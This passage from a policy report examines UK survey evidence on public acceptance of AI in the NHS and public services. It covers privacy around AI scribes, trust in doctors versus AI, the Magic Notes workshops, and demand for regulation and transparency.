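The rules on automated decisions don't cover most of the AI uses that raise privacy concerns. An AI scribe, for example, drafts a note but doesn't make decisions, so patients have to rely on general data protection law, the duty of medical confidentiality and the NHS's contracts with suppliers.

A scribe usually processes its recording of the conversation on the supplier's computers or those of a cloud company, so the supplier's systems handle everything said in the room, including remarks the doctor leaves out of the final note. The contract and the system's settings determine how long the recording is kept and whether any of the supplier's employees can access it. The doctor checks the scribe's draft note and saves it in the patient's record, where other staff with access to that record can read it.

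In law, the hospital or GP practice is the "controller", which decides how to use the data. The supplier is normally a "processor", which has to follow the controller's instructions. A patient who wants to know what happened to a recording should start by asking the hospital or practice.

Shared data platforms involve more organisations. The best-known platform is NHS England's Federated Data Platform, which uses software from the American company Palantir. It lets hospitals combine information from their separate systems, such as waiting lists and operating theatre bookings. Hospital staff should see only what their jobs require, and Palantir may use the data only on the NHS's instructions. Patients can't check this themselves, so their confidence depends largely on how much they trust the NHS to supervise the company.

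### What patients think

The charitable programme Understanding Patient Data surveyed 1,279 UK adults from 14 to 18 May 2026 for its *UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*. Of these, 89% were comfortable with the use of their own health data, including 49% who said it depended on the situation and about 40% who were comfortable without conditions.

Confidence that the data is secure fell from 58% in July 2025 to 52%. Among people comfortable with the use of their data, 44% still worried about the wrong people getting access and 40% about security and cyberattacks. Privacy fears are common even among these people, which is consistent with the 46% who chose privacy in the Ipsos poll.

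People were less keen on technology than on other uses of health data.

| Use of patient data | Supported by |
|---|---|
| NHS work with universities and researchers | about 50% |
| Research | 45% |
| Planning services | 43% |
| NHS work with technology companies | 35% |
| Developing AI and digital tools | 35% |
| AI tools to free up time for doctors and nurses | 35% |

The last figure is close to the Ipsos result. Saving staff time was one of the most popular benefits of AI in the poll, but only a third of people chose it from Ipsos's list.

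Many people misunderstood what protection they had. Twenty-seven per cent thought they had opted out of sharing their data, but the official opt-out rate was under 6%. Even allowing for an unrepresentative sample, roughly one person in five may wrongly believe they have opted out. Another 36% didn't know they could opt out. England's national opt-out covers research and planning, so it wouldn't stop a hospital from sharing a patient's records for their own treatment.

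News stories about Palantir seem to have affected people's plans more than their opinions. Of the third who remembered seeing any, 41% said the stories had made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out, and 29% said they had not. They were evenly divided on whether the stories had made them more supportive of using patient data. By contrast, 51% of those who remembered coverage of the Single Patient Record, a planned shared record for each patient in England, said that coverage had made them more supportive.

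These figures rely on people judging their own reactions to the news, which they often do badly. A third of those who recalled stories about Palantir said the stories had made them more supportive, which is odd because much of the company's press has been hostile. Some may have been giving their existing opinion of the NHS instead.

### Officials' own AI accounts

A contract with a supplier doesn't protect people if staff use other tools. A substantial number of Deloitte's interviewees used personal AI accounts at work. One interviewee, a combined authority director who paid for ChatGPT, asked, "are we supposed to trade in laptops for typewriters?"

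Deloitte doesn't report what the officials typed into these accounts. Using ChatGPT to tidy up a speech puts nobody's privacy at risk, but if an official pastes in a resident's complaint, the resident's details go to a company that may have no agreement with the council about how to handle them. Depending on the account's settings, the company might also use the text to train future models.

The council would probably have no record of this. If the resident asked what data it held about them and who had received it, the council could unknowingly give a wrong answer. An official could also follow a personal chatbot's advice on whether to approve an application, and neither the applicant nor the official's manager would know that AI had influenced the decision.

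The director carried on using a personal account after their boss objected, so a ban on personal accounts might not work. If Deloitte is right that the official tools fall short, giving staff a better one would protect residents' data more than another warning would.

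## Which uses of AI do people accept, and what changes their minds?

In a poll for Nesta, the innovation charity, only 28% of UK adults supported the use of AI in policing and criminal justice. But in *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 91% thought facial recognition would benefit policing. The questions differed, and someone can see a benefit in a tool and still oppose it. Even so, naming the tool probably explains much of the gap, because "AI in policing" is vague, while "facial recognition" suggests an officer finding a wanted criminal or a missing person.

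People tend to accept AI that helps professionals with clearly useful tasks, such as spotting tumours. They are warier of AI that decides what they are entitled to or replaces someone who looks after them. There is less evidence about what changes their minds. Learning about a particular tool probably makes people more willing to accept it, but Britons have not grown to like AI more as they have used it more, and many want stronger protections.

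### Shorter waits and cheaper paperwork

In Ipsos' *UK public prefers cautious AI integration in public services*, 52% preferred the NHS to keep triage (deciding how urgently each patient needs care) led by humans, while 38% supported using AI to speed it up. People who preferred humans cited trust in human judgement and a wish for personal contact, while supporters of AI mainly wanted shorter waits. Women were more likely than men to prefer human-led triage (59% against 44%).

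The answers come from 3,727 adults, apparently in the same June 2025 survey that Ipsos ran for the Tony Blair Institute. Twice as many called AI a risk to the economy as called it an opportunity, but they were much more closely divided on AI triage, which was presented to them as a way to get faster service.

Ipsos also asked about using AI for administrative work in the public sector to save money. Forty-one per cent were comfortable with this, but only 32% if it led to job losses. The software would be the same either way, so some people object less to the technology than to the job losses it might cause.

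Most people (60%) wanted the government to be cautious about AI, while 23% wanted it to adopt AI rapidly. Ipsos described caution as protecting jobs and giving people time to adapt, and rapid adoption as a way to lead in creating AI jobs. The 60% is therefore better evidence of people's views on employment than of their views on errors or privacy.

*Navigating the AI Transition*, an earlier summary of Ipsos' research, describes most people as comfortable with AI that improves traffic flow, looks for known criminals or helps to diagnose disease. People were uncomfortable with AI assessing benefit claims or marking exams without human oversight. In either case, a mistake could make someone lose money or a university place.

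### Eight uses compared

The Ada Lovelace and Turing survey is the best British source on particular uses of AI. It covered 3,513 adults from NatCen's randomly recruited panel in October and November 2024, and 62% of those invited took part. The researchers interviewed 222 people by phone, including people who did not use the internet. They asked about benefit and concern separately, so respondents could report both.

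| Use of AI | Think it beneficial | Concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 91% | 39% |
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 63% | 47% |
| Robots that give physical care | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing who is eligible for benefits | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 36% | 63% |

In the survey, 86% of people thought software that assesses cancer risk from a scan was beneficial, and it had the best balance of perceived benefit over concern of the eight uses covered. Perceived benefit also outweighed concern for software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan.

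The two figures for facial recognition add up to 130%, so at least 30% of respondents thought it beneficial and were also concerned about it. When a poll asks a single question about risk or opportunity, as the December poll did, these people have to choose one or answer "both equally".

Fear of losing human contact was strongest where AI would provide care. With care robots, 82% worried that people would miss out on human interaction, and 68% had a similar worry about mental health chatbots.

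Averages can hide the views of people who have more reason to worry. Fifty-seven per cent of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the public. On welfare benefits, 71% of Black respondents were concerned, compared with 59% overall. Only 198 Black people took part, so their figures could be off by about seven points, but the gaps are larger. People on low incomes also saw less benefit relative to their concerns, even after the researchers allowed for age, education and digital skills.

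### What patients expect from the NHS

People are most open to AI in health, but support falls when they picture it influencing a doctor's decision. The polling firm Focaldata surveyed 2,093 adults online from 24 to 30 March 2026 for King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026). It found that 37% supported AI helping clinicians to diagnose illness, interpret tests or choose treatments, while 38% opposed it. Strong opponents (15%) outnumbered strong supporters (8%).

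Ipsos asked people whether an AI system or a doctor was more likely to get the right outcome. Half the sample read about "a doctor" and the other half about a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

| Task | Trust a doctor more | Trust a tired doctor more |
|---|---|---|
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 55% |
| Deciding whom A&E treats first | 65% | 50% |
| Predicting who is at risk of a stroke | 58% | 45% |
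| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 40% |

A few words about the doctor's day lowered trust in the doctor by 11 to 23 points. In most surveys, people may be comparing AI with an ideal doctor, while the one they meet may have been working for ten hours. How much of the lost trust moved to AI depended on the task. For therapy, the doctor lost 23 points, but the share who trusted AI more rose by only seven, from 5% to 12%. For skin cancer, the doctor lost 11 points, and the share who trusted AI more also rose by seven, from 17% to 24%.

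Three-quarters of people (76%) wanted official approval and regulation of AI tools used in patient care, even if this slowed adoption. If an approved system disagreed with their doctor, 55% wanted a second doctor to review the diagnosis and 26% wanted their own doctor to decide. Only 7% would follow the AI based on evidence that it was more accurate.

Similar shares of people wanted advance notice and a chance to opt out for every use of AI in the survey. Sixty-three per cent wanted this when AI suggests diagnoses from test results, 59% when it writes up an appointment, and 58% both when it checks X-rays and when it decides a patient's place in the queue. The NHS has no duty to offer patients an opt-out from AI in their direct care. It is easy to turn off AI note-taking for one appointment, but a hospital that let patients opt out of an AI queue would have to keep a second way of ranking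 them.

King's also tested what people want in return for accepting AI. Half the sample chose between saving money and better care, and 74% put care first. The other half chose between saving money and freeing up clinicians' time, and only 54% put time first. The promise of more time for staff, which Deloitte and ministers often make, may therefore be less persuasive than evidence that patients get better treatment.

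### What separates accepted from rejected uses

High stakes alone don't put people off AI. People like AI that reads cancer scans much more than AI that assesses benefit claims, even though a missed cancer can kill. Worry about over-reliance on AI was no lower for cancer scans, at 64% compared with 60% for benefits.

The clearest difference between using AI to detect cancer and using it in the benefits system is what people expect to gain. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 85% thought AI could detect cancer earlier. For benefits, the most popular advantages were a faster and easier process (52%) and saving money (43%). An earlier diagnosis helps the patient, but claimants may suspect that the savings will come from refused claims.

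An earlier round of the government's tracker fits this explanation. When DSIT asked people to choose between pairs of possible uses, they were particularly positive about detecting cancer and identifying people who need financial support. Officials could use the same income records to find someone who is missing out on a benefit or to question someone's claim to it.

People also care whether a person is in charge. Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, surveyed internet users in 44 countries for the consultancy BCG. Sixty-six per cent were comfortable with round-the-clock help from chatbots and similar tools, but only 52% were comfortable with automated decisions on access to public services, the lowest of the nine uses. Nearly two-thirds wanted a human involved in every case or at least in complex ones.

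Facial recognition doesn't fit this pattern well. A false match could lead to an arrest, and the police usually scan people's faces without their consent. But the benefit is easy to picture, and most respondents probably imagine the police looking for someone other than themselves.

None of these surveys can show how much each feature matters, because the uses differ in several ways at once. DSIT's choice test came closest. In that test, people's answers depended more on the application than on the particular risks or benefits attached to it. NatCen (2025) found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think the benefits outweighed their concerns across a range of uses, so the same safeguards won't satisfy everyone.

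### The Magic Notes workshops

Nesta's findings of December 2025 seem to show a large shift in opinion. In its poll of 2,050 adults, which Opinium conducted from 19 to 21 November, 41% called AI dangerous and unfit for the public sector. After workshops about one tool, 74% of participants thought the tool's benefits outweighed its risks.

The poll question was milder than the press release suggested. According to Nesta's *Five essential insights for public sector managers on AI and public trust*, the statement described AI as a "dangerous and/or unproven technology", so someone who only wanted more testing could have chosen it. The alternative, which 29% chose, was that AI could be transformative and should be widely adopted.

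The figure for trust is also uncertain. Nesta's press release says that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, but its guide for managers gives 23% from the same poll. Nesta doesn't explain the difference, though the two figures may come from different questions. By either figure, most people did not express trust.

The workshops were about Magic Notes, an AI scribe made by the British company Beam, which drafts summaries that social workers must check. Nesta's *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?* describes 18 sessions with 137 people between 22 September and 5 October 2025. The 74% is a share of the 101 participants whom Nesta chose to broadly reflect the population. The other 36 were receiving social care, and Nesta reported their views separately.

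Each session lasted about three and a half hours, and participants received £70 or £90. They watched videos about AI and the tool, discussed its risks and voted on a series of questions.

| After the workshop | Agreed or positive | Disagreed or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling about the tool's use in public services | 83% | 10% |
| It will benefit social care | 86% | 5% |
| Its benefits outweigh its risks | 74% | 11% |
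| I am comfortable with the level of risk | 72% | 15% |

These votes don't show that the workshops changed anyone's mind about Magic Notes, because Nesta didn't ask participants what they thought of the tool at the start. They might have liked a note-taking tool just as much after a two-minute description. The 74% and the 41% can't be compared either, because the poll was taken six weeks after the workshops, with different people, and covered the whole public sector.

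Nesta measured trust in the public sector's use of AI before and after, and the share of the 136 participants who trusted it rose from 46% to 58%, a net gain of about 16 people. There was no comparison group, and participants could tell what the organisers hoped to achieve, so some of the gain may be politeness. Nesta didn't report whether the gain lasted.

Participants also depended on Beam for much of what they learned. Their information came mainly from surveys and interviews in more than 50 council pilots and from tests by Beam's engineers, though an independent expert assessed it. Beam also checked the video scripts for accuracy and balance. Many participants were impressed that 93% of social workers in the pilots valued the tool, and fewer might have voted in favour if an independent trial had found weaker results.

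Workshops are better at revealing people's reasons than at measuring national opinion. Even if Nesta had picked its 101 participants at random, the margin of error on the 74% would be about ±9 points. But the discussions brought out objections that a tick-box poll would miss. One participant asked about overworked social workers, "are they actually going to check the notes?" Another, a manager, admitted that their first thought had been to give five extra cases to staff who saved time.

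People also questioned the timing, since more than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes. In the poll, 52% wanted public consultation before AI is introduced in the public sector, and 20% would leave the decision to experts.

### Does using AI make people like it?

Carrasco and colleagues report that people with more experience of AI are more likely to think its benefits in government outweigh the risks. The share who think so rises from 9% of those with no experience to 26% of basic users, 36% of intermediate users, 52% of advanced users and 59% of self-described experts. BCG, which advises governments on technology, recommends that they build people's skills to make them more comfortable with AI.

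The pattern has several possible explanations. People who like AI may use it more and so become better at it. People who try it and dislike it may give up before they reach the expert group. Younger and better-educated people, or those whose jobs have improved with AI, may be both more skilled and more hopeful. Respondents also rated their own expertise, and enthusiasts may exaggerate theirs.

BCG's figures allow a rough test of the claim that people come to support AI as they get better at using it. The share of people who rated themselves intermediate or better rose by ten points between 2024 and 2026, to 64%. About 43% of that group think the benefits outweigh the risks, compared with about 23% of everyone else. If greater skill had turned people into supporters at those rates, overall support should have risen by about two points, but it rose by 0.4. This is weak evidence against the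 claim, because two points is a small change and bad news about AI could have offset it. Comfort with AI rose by 4.8 points.

British evidence gives the theory less support. The Tony Blair Institute found a similar gap between users and non-users in 2025, but general opinion has worsened since then even as AI use has spread. In a survey of 2,055 adults, King's College London found that the share who saw more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Half of Britons told Ipsos that they use AI tools they don't fully trust, so wider use is a poor measure of approval.

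The King's healthcare survey shows no simple link between age groups' use of chatbots and their views on AI in medicine.

| Age | Have used an AI chatbot | Oppose AI in clinical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 24 | 88% | 49% |
| 25 to 34 | 92% | 36% |
| 35 to 44 | 81% | 38% |
| 45 to 54 | 77% | 35% |
| 55 to 64 | 61% | 41% |
| 65 and over | 46% | 36% |

People aged 25 to 34 were twice as likely as pensioners to have used a chatbot, but the two groups were equally opposed to AI in clinical decisions. The youngest adults were heavy users and the most opposed. Only 222 of them were in the sample, so their figure could be seven points too high or too low.

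Seeing AI used in a consultation might affect people's opinions more than using ChatGPT at home. In the same survey, 8% said a health professional had used an AI chatbot in a consultation with them, and 54% of that group had felt comfortable with it. Among everyone else, only 24% expected to feel comfortable. But the first group was only 171 people, and doctors may be more likely to use a chatbot openly with patients who seem relaxed about it. A fair test would introduce a tool in some surgeries chosen at random and compare their patients' opinions with those of patients elsewhere.

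Carrasco and colleagues also found that experts were more reluctant than advanced users to let AI agents act for them. They attribute novices' caution largely to perception and experts' caution to knowledge of real risks. If that is right, teaching people more about AI could eventually make some of them less willing to accept it.

### Better information or real guarantees?

Some of the public's ideas about AI are wrong. In the King's survey, people guessed on average that 39% of GPs used AI for clinical decisions, but a 2025 survey of GPs found that 8% did. Only 18% of people in the Ada Lovelace survey had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. Supporters of faster adoption therefore want to tell people more. According to Computing's *AI scepticism threatens UK’s ‘superpower’ ambitions, says Tony Blair Institute*, the institute proposed visible campaigns about practical gains,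 such as shorter NHS waiting lists, along with regulation to make AI trustworthy.

In the Ada Lovelace survey, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. This was the most common answer, followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information about how AI had reached a decision (61%). In later polling for the institute, reported by TechRound, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers.

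On 24 November 2026, *Citizens want the benefits of AI* (Hale, 2026) described a new report whose respondents also wanted to know how decisions are made and how governments use AI. An explanation informs people and also protects them, because it is hard to challenge a refusal without knowing the reason for it. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 62% thought an explanation should always accompany an AI decision, and only 8% thought accuracy mattered more.

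People may want the details of algorithms published even if they don't plan to read them, and a leaflet about the advantages of AI would not meet that demand. *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a BritainThinks study for the government, found that participants had little personal interest in these details but still wanted them published, and expected journalists and researchers to examine them.

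The evidence favours guarantees, but not conclusively. Survey respondents can easily tick laws and appeals on a list, and those who say regulation would reassure them may still worry after Parliament passes it. Participants in the Magic Notes workshops learned about the tool and its safeguards together, so the workshops can't show the effect of each. An experiment could separate these effects by describing the same tool to everyone but promising only half of them a human check and a right of appeal.

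Learning more about an AI system reassures people only if the facts are reassuring. The fraud model for benefit advances, for example, flags older people and foreign nationals unusually often. Retraining the model might fix that, but an advertising campaign can't.

For Magic Notes, 89% of participants named human oversight among the most important safeguards. Nesta therefore treats their approval as conditional, so Beam would have to ask the public again if it removed the social worker's check or extended the tool to recommend who should receive care.
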